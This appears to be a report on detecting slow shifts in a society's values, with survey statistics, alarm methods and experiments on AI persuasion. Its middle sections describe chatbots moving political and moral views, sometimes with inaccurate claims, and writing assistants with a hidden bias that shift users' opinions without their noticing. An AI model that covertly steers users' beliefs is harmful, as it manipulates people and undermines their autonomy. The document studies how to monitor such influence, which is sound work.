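The other explanation is that gay people came out to those around them. The share of Americans who said they had a gay friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67.0% in 2008. In Rosenfeld's statistical model, having a gay friend or acquaintance raises a person's chance of supporting same-sex marriage from, for example, 35% to 53%. But people may have come out mainly to friends they expected to be sympathetic. Rosenfeld adjusted for party, region, generation and other characteristics, which only partly solves this problem.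 Support for same-sex marriage also lagged about 17 years behind acquaintance with gay people, so any effect was slow.

Campaigners also learned to talk about love and commitment, which may have made their case more persuasive. Money is a poor explanation for the shift, because in the early 1990s the main national groups opposing gay rights had more than ten times the income of those supporting them.

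### Whether the alarm was false

Americans who accepted all the figures could still have disagreed about what the alarm meant. Someone who believes that marriage is only between a man and a woman might say that a president's speeches, sympathetic television characters and activists' efforts to reframe the issue had distorted public opinion. A supporter of same-sex marriage might reply that the old hostility was the distorted view, because most people had heard about gay people only from leaders who condemned them.

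The way the change happened favours the supporter's view, because opponents could argue freely and had more money, and many people learned about gay lives from their own friends and relatives. But this is a judgement about the process, which an analyst cannot infer from the size of the unexplained part of the shift.

The disagreement has since reversed. The Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026) reports that support for same-sex marriage fell from 71% in 2022 and 2023 to 65% in May 2026, mostly because of Republicans. Baptist News Global reports that 55% of Republicans were in favour in 2021 and 2022, and *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026) reports that 37% were in 2026. Some of that drop could come from supporters leaving the party or opponents joining it, but only a survey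 that follows the same people over time could show this.

Baptist News Global attributes the earlier part of the decline to a renewed right-wing campaign against LGBTQ people. In Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US*, Tony Perkins, who heads the conservative Family Research Council, instead blames what followed legalisation, including commercial surrogacy and pressure on employees to affirm new sexual identities. Whether people see the decline as manipulation or recovery may therefore depend on whether they saw the earlier rise as progress or corruption.

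A forecast based on the earlier trend would have missed the fall. In 2013, Baunach predicted that an overwhelming majority would soon support same-sex marriage if the trend continued. But she also told Vedantam (2013) that the trend could be reversed, because many Americans were still open to persuasion.

The gap between pollsters is larger than the recent fall in support for same-sex marriage. Christian Today reports that a YouGov poll in July 2026 found 54% support, 11 points below Gallup. Opposition was 32% in both. The difference lies in the 13% who told YouGov they were "not sure", so a monitor that switched from Gallup to YouGov could record an 11-point drop in support even if nobody had turned against it.

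### How small a shift a survey can reveal

Chance alone makes survey results vary. If about half the population supports something, and an analyst compares two simple random samples of 1,500 people, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 points. A difference of 3.6 points is just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But if the true change were 3.6 points, the surveys would miss it about half the time. To catch a change four times out of five, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5 points.

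A drift of half a point a year would therefore take about ten years to detect. Most attitudes move more slowly than that. Rosenfeld's median rate of change was 0.24 points a year, and a drift at that rate would take about 21 years. By contrast, the 11-point fall in hostility to gay sex between 1991 and 1993 was easy to detect.

Using every survey in between helps a little. With 1,500 people interviewed every year, a trend line would show the half-point drift after about eight years. But the General Social Survey samples people in clusters, and neighbours tend to resemble one another, so its results are less precise than those of a simple random sample of the same size.

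The calculation also covers only the total change. An unexplained shift is harder to detect because the forecast has its own error. If that error is typically 2 points, the smallest shift that an analyst can reliably detect rises from 5 points to about 7.6, and the wait before detection grows from ten years to fifteen.

Larger samples would help only to a limited extent. Each survey would need about 157,000 people to detect a change of half a percentage point in a single year. Even then, a small change in wording or in how people take the survey could easily shift the answers by more than that.

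### Ignorance in the remainder, corruption in the forecast

How much of a shift is unexplained depends on what the analyst knows. The General Social Survey had no question on whether people had gay friends, relatives or co-workers until 2006, so an analyst who relied on it in the 1990s could not have included such contact in a forecast of attitudes toward gay people. *Newsweek*'s polls did have such a question, and an analyst with their data might have explained part of the same shift.

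Naming a cause after the fact is not enough to explain an attitude shift. *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change* reports that only 61 trend studies, about a fifth of those it counted, tested a cause other than age, period or cohort. Most of the causes were vague, such as "the media". Analysts cannot subtract the effect of a cause they cannot measure, and they need other evidence to trace a shift to a particular campaign.

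A small remainder can be just as misleading. Suppose that a government rewrites the school curriculum to teach contempt for a minority, and that each new cohort of adults is 30 points more hostile than the people it replaces. If adult life lasts about 60 years, roughly one adult in 60 is replaced each year, and hostility in the whole population rises by

30 / 60 = 0.5 points a year.

Surveys of all adults would take about ten years to reveal this. An analyst using Firebaugh's method would then attribute the whole rise to cohort replacement, a known cause, and find nothing left to explain. Comparing 18-year-olds with those of a few years earlier would reveal the change much sooner, since a 30-point gap shows up even in a small sample. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that people have settled many of their views by 18, so a monitor should survey teenagers as well. The monitor should also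 ask why a new cohort differs before accepting cohort replacement as an explanation.

Corruption can also enter the forecast if the analyst keeps updating it. Suppose she re-estimates the trend every year from the previous ten years of surveys. A steady drift of half a point a year soon becomes the trend she expects. After 20 years the population has moved by 10 points, but the unexplained remainder is close to zero.

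She can guard against this by also keeping an old forecast that she never revises. The gap between it and the survey results would show the full 10 points. But harmless changes would also widen the gap as the forecast aged. Davis (2011) argued from 38 years of General Social Survey data that the long-running liberal influence of rising education and cohort replacement was slowly weakening. If a forecast from the 1970s had assumed a constant influence, survey results would by now look more conservative than it predicted, even if nobody had manipulated anyone.

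## Tracing a shift to propaganda or to AI systems

Before blaming an unexplained shift on a propaganda campaign or an AI system, a monitor needs evidence that the campaign or system can move people's views in the observed direction, and that enough people were exposed to it at the right time. Experiments can measure how much it changes views, but they rarely show how many people it reaches in ordinary life. A monitor can learn that from records of what people read and heard, though the records don't show what those people would have thought without the exposure.

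### Randomised exposure, uneven rollout and platform records

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who meets the influence. The groups are then alike on average, so a later difference in their views, if it is too large to be chance, is the effect of the influence. The researchers must be able to give or withhold it, which is hard once a chatbot is on everyone's phone. They can randomise encouragement instead, as Chen and Yang did when they sent some Beijing students newsletters and quizzes about foreign news. Suppose that encouragement raises the share of people who ask a chatbot for moral advice from 30% to 50%, and moves the whole group's average opinion by 1 point on a 100-point scale. Only the extra 20% started because of the encouragement, so the average effect on them is

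1 / 0.2 = 5 points,

provided that the encouragement did not change opinions in any other way. Such experiments usually run for weeks or months, so they miss slow changes. They also miss whatever users pass on to people who never touch the chatbot.

When an influence reaches some places before others for reasons unrelated to people's opinions, the difference in timing can serve as a natural experiment. Historians of propaganda have used the limited range of radio transmitters this way. If a company launches an assistant in one country in March and in a similar country in September, a monitor can survey both countries in February and August and compare the changes. The comparison is misleading if the company launched first where opinion was already changing, for instance because the population was younger. It also misses any effect that takes longer than six months to appear, because the second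 country gets the assistant in September.

Platform records, such as chat logs, show what text each user received and when. Researchers need the company's cooperation to use them, and some way of protecting users' privacy. The records don't show what people believed afterward, and someone who asks a chatbot about assisted dying may already have been changing her mind.

### Chatbots that argue about politics

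The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after. The treatment group talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

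The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Of eight strategies the researchers tried, telling a model to give plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to reframe the issue in moral terms worked worse than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. This suggests that much of the effect came from changing people's factual beliefs rather than their values. Many of the models' claims were wrong, however. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time otherwise. A monitor would have to check what a chatbot had told people, because sound evidence and invented statistics can shift poll results by the same amount.

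*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. The effect reached double digits in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had firm views about it. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so this knowledge does not fully protect people.

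A monitor may also want to know whether AI systems are more dangerous than human propagandists. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than champion debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When the researchers held the models to human message lengths and typing speeds, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The advantage therefore seems to come from the number of claims a model can make in a few minutes. People were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims they were given had almost no bearing on whether they thought their partner had made things up.

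### Writing assistants with a hidden bias

People who argue with a chatbot know they are hearing arguments, but a writing assistant can influence them less visibly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one answer changed both what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards.

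Members of the same team published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in two experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested phrases, all in favour of testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. People who instead read the AI's arguments as a list before writing moved less, so the arguments do not explain the whole effect.

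In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and weeks later had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who received AI suggestions again moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the suggestions were biased and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

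Warnings may work better against influences that people can see. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief warning gave people some protection from a chatbot that openly argued with them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings also helped people who classified tissue samples in a made-up medical task with advice from a biased AI. A monitor still can't assume that a population is safe just because its chatbots carry a disclaimer.

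The *Science Advances* team deliberately biased the assistant and measured only short-term effects. Their results show that an assistant could shift opinion without its users noticing, but not that any product on the market has done so.

### A small experiment on moral judgement

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgments, which are closer to values than opinions on fracking or a presidential candidate are. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a neutral chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was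 below 5.

| Condition | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants' judgements moved in the direction the chatbot pushed and stayed there for two weeks. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew, but the further movement after the first day was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers conclude that people did not notice the manipulation. This evidence is indirect, because people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

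The sample was small and unrepresentative, with 53 people, aged 23 on average, who had answered advertisements and emails at the University of Hong Kong. Six of them did not return for the follow-up. The chatbot also always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway when a question is repeated, because they are partly accidental. The neutral condition could not reveal such a drift because its average rating was near the middle from the start. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this explanation out, but randomly assigning the direction in which the chatbot argued would have been more convincing.

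It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. A participant might have come to think that the manager had a good excuse while disapproving of favouritism as much as before. People's views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers did not change consistently. A test of values would need scenarios that the chatbot had never discussed.

### Searching conversations for distorted values

The participants in these experiments had not sought an AI's help of their own accord. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude to study people who had. They distinguish actual distortion of value judgements from the potential for it. A conversation has that potential if the user hands moral questions over to the assistant. In mild cases the user occasionally asks for its opinion on a moral matter, and in severe cases the user routinely relies on it for moral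 judgement.

A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger one rated the potential for distortion in the rest on four levels, from none to severe. The most common kind of severe potential was for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Signs of actual distortion, such as regret over a message the AI wrote, were rarer, and the researchers found none for value judgements.

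The ratings are approximate. On a test set, the larger model came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard for a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the conversations it rated severe.

The method can also miss problems that matter more for a whole society than for one user. It examines each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person whose views change over a year of chats. It also looks for troubling conversations, so a slight bias across millions of calm, helpful answers might never score above mild. Most users of the biased writing assistant saw nothing wrong with it, and a model that rates transcripts could miss the bias too, especially if it shares it.

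Records alone are also poor evidence of causes. Among conversations on which users sent feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Two new Claude models came out around that time, but the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed too. Sharma and colleagues therefore do not attribute the rise to the models.

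### Why laboratory effects don't add up to a national change

Even if an experiment finds a 10-point effect, a chatbot with enough users probably would not move a country by 10 points, partly because most effects fade.

| Source | What changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | 2 weeks | All |
| Vargiu and Nai | Support for a candidate | 1 month | About a third |
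| Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy views, 2025 study | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy views, 2026 study | 5–10 months | About 14% |

The only experiment in which the effect did not fade is also by far the smallest. Changes in feelings may fade faster than changes in opinions. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that a five-minute chat made people nearly 10 points warmer towards supporters of the other party, but most of this change disappeared within a week.

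Exposure is another obstacle. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that a chatbot changed views on immigration about as much as a video of a human advocate. But when they advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement sent the chatbot two or more messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would change about 57,000 votes. People who see a message may also pay less attention to it than they would in a survey. Experts consulted by Chen and colleagues guessed that a video advertisement would have between 1% and 60% of its experimental effect in real life, with a median of 14%.

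This obstacle protects people from campaigners more than from the companies whose assistants they already use every day. But people who choose to use an assistant may respond differently from those whom researchers assign to one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's. People's views may also shift in different directions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that chatbots persuade moderates but may entrench people with extreme views. A national average would combine these two effects.

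Outside experiments, people hear from the other side too. The chatbots for Harris and Trump pushed voters in opposite directions, so if both had campaigned nationally, much of their influence would have cancelled out. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of only 83 people, 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one. Competition offers less protection if all the popular assistants lean the same way.

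A rough calculation shows how much depends on these conditions. Suppose that half of a country's adults use an assistant that favours one side of a moral dispute, that a tenth of these users discuss the issue with it once, and that each conversation moves them by 10 points. The national average moves by

0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5 points,

and if 14% of this remains some months later, the lasting change is less than 0.1 points. No ordinary survey would detect it. But suppose instead that every user returns to the subject each month, that each conversation adds another 10 points, and that 40% of any shift survives until the next one. Just after a conversation, the users' total shift would settle at

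10 + 4 + 1.6 + … ≈ 16.7 points,

which moves the national average by about 8 points. The second case is probably too pessimistic, because people who have already heard the arguments should move less each time. No one knows which case is closer to reality. Hackenburg and colleagues name the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

### What only AI companies can see

To settle that question, researchers would need to know how often people discuss moral issues with an assistant, what it tells them and how their views change over the following years. AI companies hold most of this information. They have users' conversation histories and know which model version and hidden instructions were used for each person on each day. Only they can run large experiments on their products, by giving different versions to random groups of users.

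*Playing with the dials of belief* points out that outsiders have limited insight into how companies configure their assistants, how often they change the settings and what the overall effects are. Researchers can ask an assistant the same questions every month and keep the answers. This would reveal a change in its slant, but not what it says to users whose histories it remembers. Researchers can also ask volunteers for their chat logs, though volunteers may not be typical users.

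They usually need a company's invitation for anything more. Two of the four researchers who searched Claude's conversations for *Who's in Charge?* worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, though the team published its rating instructions so others can use them. Shi and colleagues got conversation data from OpenAI for a 28-day study of 981 people who talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Participants became more inclined to talk to AI, and less inclined to talk to humans, about personal matters, but only if their conversations had turned personal. Getting advice from AI may therefore lead people to seek more of it. A company that can refuse requests for data can decide which questions about its products get answered.

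Wider access also has risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the 2026 persuasion experiments, does not let researchers share full sets of transcripts. The transcripts often contain personal data, and anyone who knew which conversations had changed people's minds could use them to train a more persuasive model.

Access matters most before an influence becomes universal, because afterwards there are no unexposed people to compare with. A company could preserve a comparison group by withholding each major update from a random set of users for a year and surveying both groups. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, catching a half-point difference four times out of five takes about

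2 × (2.8 × 25 / 0.5)² ≈ 39,000 people in each group.

That sample size is far beyond most national surveys but easy to reach for a company with hundreds of millions of users. But comparing users of the old and new models would show only the effect of whatever differs between the two. If both models share a slant, both groups drift together and the difference between them is zero. Paying a random group to give up AI assistants would avoid this problem, but a few months without them may not reverse the effects of years of use.

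A monitor without a comparison group can still compare issues. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that some conversations with an AI moved people's views on the topic discussed, but not on three other issues. Suppose an update makes an assistant favour assisted dying but leaves its answers on nuclear power unchanged. If opinion starts to move soon afterwards on assisted dying but not on nuclear power, the assistant is a plausible cause, provided that nothing else, such as a famous court case, explains the difference. This comparison would miss a change in a general value, such as respect for authority, because that could move opinion on many issues at once.

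## Combining indicators and deciding when to raise the alarm

A survey series, a concentration index and a count of punished critics can each give a false warning, and if corruption is rare, most warnings will be false even from a good indicator. Monitors therefore have to decide how much agreement between indicators to require before they raise an alarm, and how long they can safely wait for that agreement.

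### Why most warnings of a rare event are wrong

Suppose that value corruption begins in 1% of years in a typical country. An indicator gives a warning in 80% of the years when it begins and in 5% of all other years. In 10,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), corruption begins 100 times and the indicator catches 80 of them. It also gives a warning in 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. The share of warnings that are right is

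80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%.

A monitor could add a second indicator that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. Both would warn in 64 of the 100 real cases and in about 25 of the others, so corruption would be present in 64 / (64 + 25) ≈ 72% of the cases where both warn. If only the first warns, the chance of corruption falls to about 3%. But requiring both warnings makes the monitor miss 36 real cases instead of 20.

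This gain depends on the two indicators making mistakes independently. Belief diversity and unexplained shifts may both be calculated from the General Social Survey, so a single change in how its staff conduct interviews could distort both. If half of the first indicator's false alarms come from a fault that also triggers the second, about 248 false alarms remain instead of 25, and a joint alarm is correct only 21% of the time. If the two always err together, that figure returns to 14%. A monitor therefore gains more from a new source of data, such as records of deleted posts, than from a new calculation on the same survey.

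The 1% base rate is a guess, because nobody has a list of dated cases of value corruption. If it were 0.1%, a single warning would be right less than 2% of the time, and two independent warnings together about 20%. Even with such a list, past cases might not give a stable rate. Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, found that political systems change in irregular bursts. The size of the changes and the time between them vary so widely that their averages appear not to settle on any value.

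### What forecasters of political instability achieved

The nearest tested precedent is a model that forecasts civil wars, genocides, state collapse and the overthrow of democracies. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues developed it for a CIA-funded task force and described it in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They compared 117 countries two years before instability began with 351 similar countries that stayed stable. The model classified about 80% of both groups correctly using four facts about each country: its regime type, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority.

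They then tested how well the model would have worked for an analyst using it from 1995 to 2004 with only the data available at the time. Each year the model ranked the world's stable countries by risk, and the top fifth counted as warnings. It caught 18 of the 21 outbreaks but also gave 233 false alarms, so only 7% of its warnings were right.

Both the 80% and the 7% accurately describe this model. USIP's *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* (2008) reports that figures like the 80% led some people to ask whether models should replace expert analysts. But a government could not simply act on each warning, because only 7% of warnings were followed by instability. The warnings were still useful, since that rate was about four times the 1.7% for all country-years in the test. Counting only the top tenth as warnings would have caught 14 outbreaks and been right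 about 11% of the time.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the same years used to test it, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explain only part of the decline.

Value corruption would be harder to monitor than the instability that Goldstone and colleagues forecast. They could count their mistakes because historians can roughly agree on when a civil war began. Their model also wouldn't detect corruption, since a corrupt society can be stable. Other things being equal, the model gives its lowest risk scores to full autocracies such as North Korea, so a regime that had locked in corrupt values would look safe.

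### Adding up weak evidence year by year

Corruption would probably continue for years, so a monitor can add up small signs over time. Statisticians devised the cumulative-sum alarm, which works this way, to catch factory machines that were slowly going out of adjustment.

The monitor takes an indicator, such as the unexplained part of a rise in hostility towards a minority, and rescales it so that normal readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that corruption would raise the average to 1. After each reading, the monitor updates a running total:

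new total = old total + reading − 0.5,

and sets it to zero if the result is negative. The 0.5 is half the rise that the monitor wants to catch. In normal times the subtraction keeps pulling the total back towards zero, while under corruption the total grows by about 0.5 per reading. The alarm goes off when it passes a threshold, here 3.

| Year | Reading | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
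| 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

No single reading here is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, yet together they set off the alarm in year 7.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. If readings follow a bell curve and their errors are unrelated from year to year, the averages are roughly as follows.

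| Threshold | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to detect corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 4 |
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 |

Raising the threshold by 1 delays the alarm by two more readings and makes false alarms about a third as frequent. An organisation that took annual readings for 200 countries would raise about five false alarms a year with a threshold of 2, and about one every 20 months with a threshold of 4.

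The table counts readings, though, not years. Six readings take 12 years if the survey runs every two years and 30 if it runs every five. An ordinary survey needs about ten years to reveal a drift of half a point a year, and choosing a different threshold doesn't remove that limit. The method also can't distinguish corruption from a lasting change in measurement, such as new wording that raises every answer.

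### Sahoo's index of human influence on culture

A monitor could also combine several indicators into one score. Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index made of four parts, each running from 0 to 1:

- Production is the share of people's attention that goes to stories, music and other works made mainly by humans.
- Selection is the share of decisions about what audiences see that a human meaningfully oversees, weighted by the size of the audience.
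- Participation is the share of people's social interaction time that they spend with other humans instead of AI systems.
- Diversity is the Shannon entropy of what AI systems produce, divided by the entropy of the society's human-made culture and capped at 1.

The index is a weighted average of the four indicators. Citizen assemblies would set the weights, with members drawn by lot and places guaranteed for cultural minorities.

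An average can hide the collapse of one part. Suppose all four parts stand at 0.8 and have equal weights. If participation falls to 0.4 as people turn to AI companions, while the other three rise to 0.9, the index falls only to 0.775. Sahoo avoids this problem by tying the alarm to the individual parts. If any part falls by more than a set number of percentage points within twelve months, regulators must hold a review, and the companies that deployed the AI systems must show that they are not at fault. He leaves the choice of threshold to the assemblies.

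Engineers similarly hold that a structure fails when its weakest essential part does. Sobkowicz (2026) applies this principle to science in *Below the Surface*. The number of papers keeps growing exponentially, but one large project could reproduce only 36 of 97 published results in psychology. *Trajectory-Aware Reliability Modeling of Democratic Systems* (2026) likewise tracks electoral fairness, free expression and judicial independence as separate components, any of which can deteriorate past a critical level.

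Watching each part separately makes false alarms more likely. If each of four independent parts has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%. A twelve-month rule also misses slow decline. If a review requires a 5-point drop within twelve months, participation could fall by 4 points a year, from 80% to 40% in a decade, without causing one. A cumulative-sum alarm or a fixed minimum would catch this, but Sahoo proposes a minimum only for diversity. That minimum is weak because it compares AI output with human culture. If both become more uniform together, the ratio stays the same, and Sahoo accepts that the assemblies would then have to reset the standard.

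No government has tried the index, and Sahoo leaves testing it to future work. Even if it works, it measures who makes and selects culture, not what people value, so a country could score close to 1 on every part while human broadcasters taught its citizens to hate a minority.

### Critical slowing down

Some researchers hope for a warning sign that works without a theory of what is going wrong. One candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from disturbances as it approaches a tipping point, because the forces that restore it weaken.

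If a fraction *φ* of any disturbance remains a year later, the correlation between one year's reading and the next is *φ*, and the variance of the readings is

variance of the yearly shocks / (1 − *φ*²).

When *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, because old shocks are still present when new ones arrive. A monitor can therefore look for rising variance and rising correlation between successive readings. In a society, for example, anger over a failed harvest might last for years when it used to fade within months.

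The best evidence comes from the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest between about AD 500 and 1300. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) used tree rings in old building timber to count how many trees people felled each year. Five times in that period, these societies abandoned their settlements, architecture and pottery styles for new ones. Before four of these changes, the correlation between the number of trees felled in one year and the next had been rising for decades. The estimated probability of such a pattern occurring by chance was 0.4%.

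Felled trees are a very indirect measure of attitudes, as Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge. Every period they studied ended in a transformation, so they could not check how often the signal appears when no transformation follows. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations under constant conditions and picked out 266 that had died out by chance. Before the crash, these populations tended to show rising correlation and variance, although no tipping point was approaching. Looking back only at cases that ended badly can therefore make a useless signal seem to work.

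*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared honeybee colonies that later collapsed with those that survived. Hive temperatures showed the trends expected from critical slowing down, but these trends barely distinguished the two groups. A falling average temperature distinguished them slightly better. In the study's simulations, detecting the signal reliably took longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. Survey records of social values can also be sparse, and the General Social Survey has produced fewer than 40 readings in half a century.

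Some results for human societies are encouraging. Krishnamurthy, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning of tipping points in impacts*, report that rising correlation in soil moisture has helped predict food crises up to six months ahead, and that machine learning shows promise for detecting tipping points in opinion about vaccines. But they add that people adapt in unpredictable ways and that suitable data are often missing. The theory also covers only some kinds of change. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that some abrupt shifts happen without slowing down beforehand, and that slowing down is not always followed by a shift. A society pushed from outside by a sudden propaganda campaign may show no such signal. Where the signal does appear, it does not show whether the coming change is good, since a slave-owning society on the verge of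 abolition might produce it too.

One model suggests that monitoring only for falling belief diversity may raise the alarm too late. Jochim and Bornholdt (2026), in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, simulated 2,500 people who copy their neighbours' opinions, favour popular ones and never return to an opinion they have given up. Before a new opinion took over, the effective number of opinion groups rose steeply as the old consensus broke up. Diversity fell only once the new opinion was already spreading. Nobody has shown that real societies behave this way, but the result is another reason to investigate rises in diversity as well as falls.

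### The timing rule

A warning is useful only if

detection time + response time < time left before correction becomes impossible.

*Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) found that in simulated fisheries, the usual warning signals increase sharply only once a collapse has begun. That can be early enough if managers can act on the cause at once, for instance by cutting the catch. But if building along the shore had destroyed the fish's habitat, restoration had to start at least 45 years before the collapse, according to Environmental Research Web (2009).

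Preparing a faster response can help more than speeding up the alarm. Values change slowly, because much of the change comes from generations replacing one another. Suppose that a society has 15 years left before the corruption becomes irreversible. A cumulative-sum alarm with annual readings and a threshold of 3 takes about 6 years to detect the problem, and reforming the schools takes 12 more to have much effect, for a total of 18 years. Lowering the threshold to 2 saves two years but triples the false alarms, and the total of 16 years is still too long. Forcing a government to disclose whom it has been paying might take 2 years, which would bring the total to 8 years with the original threshold.

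But nobody will know that the figure is 15 years. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning systems* (2023) notes that signals can show a tipping point getting closer without showing when a society will reach it, so a monitor can only work with probabilities. If it estimates a one-in-four chance that fewer than 8 years remain, any plan that takes 8 years has at least a one-in-four chance of failing.

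The rule is hardest to satisfy for AI systems, which companies can change for millions of users overnight. Sahoo admits that his assemblies, which would meet in 18-month cycles, are too slow for this. He would instead require companies to get approval before they release any new kind of AI system that affects culture. Requiring approval avoids waiting to detect harm, but it also delays harmless products and offers little protection if the harm appears only after years of use.

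### Matching the response to the evidence

With little time and weak evidence, a monitor can begin with responses that do little damage if the alarm is false. If acting on a false alarm does harm *C*, and acting on a real one brings a net benefit *B*, acting is worthwhile when the probability of corruption is above

*C* / (*C* + *B*).

The numbers below are invented, but they show how much the required confidence can differ.

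| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | Benefit if it is real | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit an AI assistant's moral advice and publish the results | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Suspend the assistant for six months | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Permanently ban a political movement | 100 | 25 | 80% |

By these figures, one indicator with a 14% chance of being right justifies the audit. Two independent indicators, with a 72% chance, justify the suspension but not the ban. Reversible measures need less confidence because their harm can stop once the mistake is discovered. The least disruptive measures also improve the evidence. Before trying to influence anyone's views, the monitor can run a new survey, use a placebo list or request a company's chat logs, any of which can raise the 14% probability to 72% or lower it to 3%.

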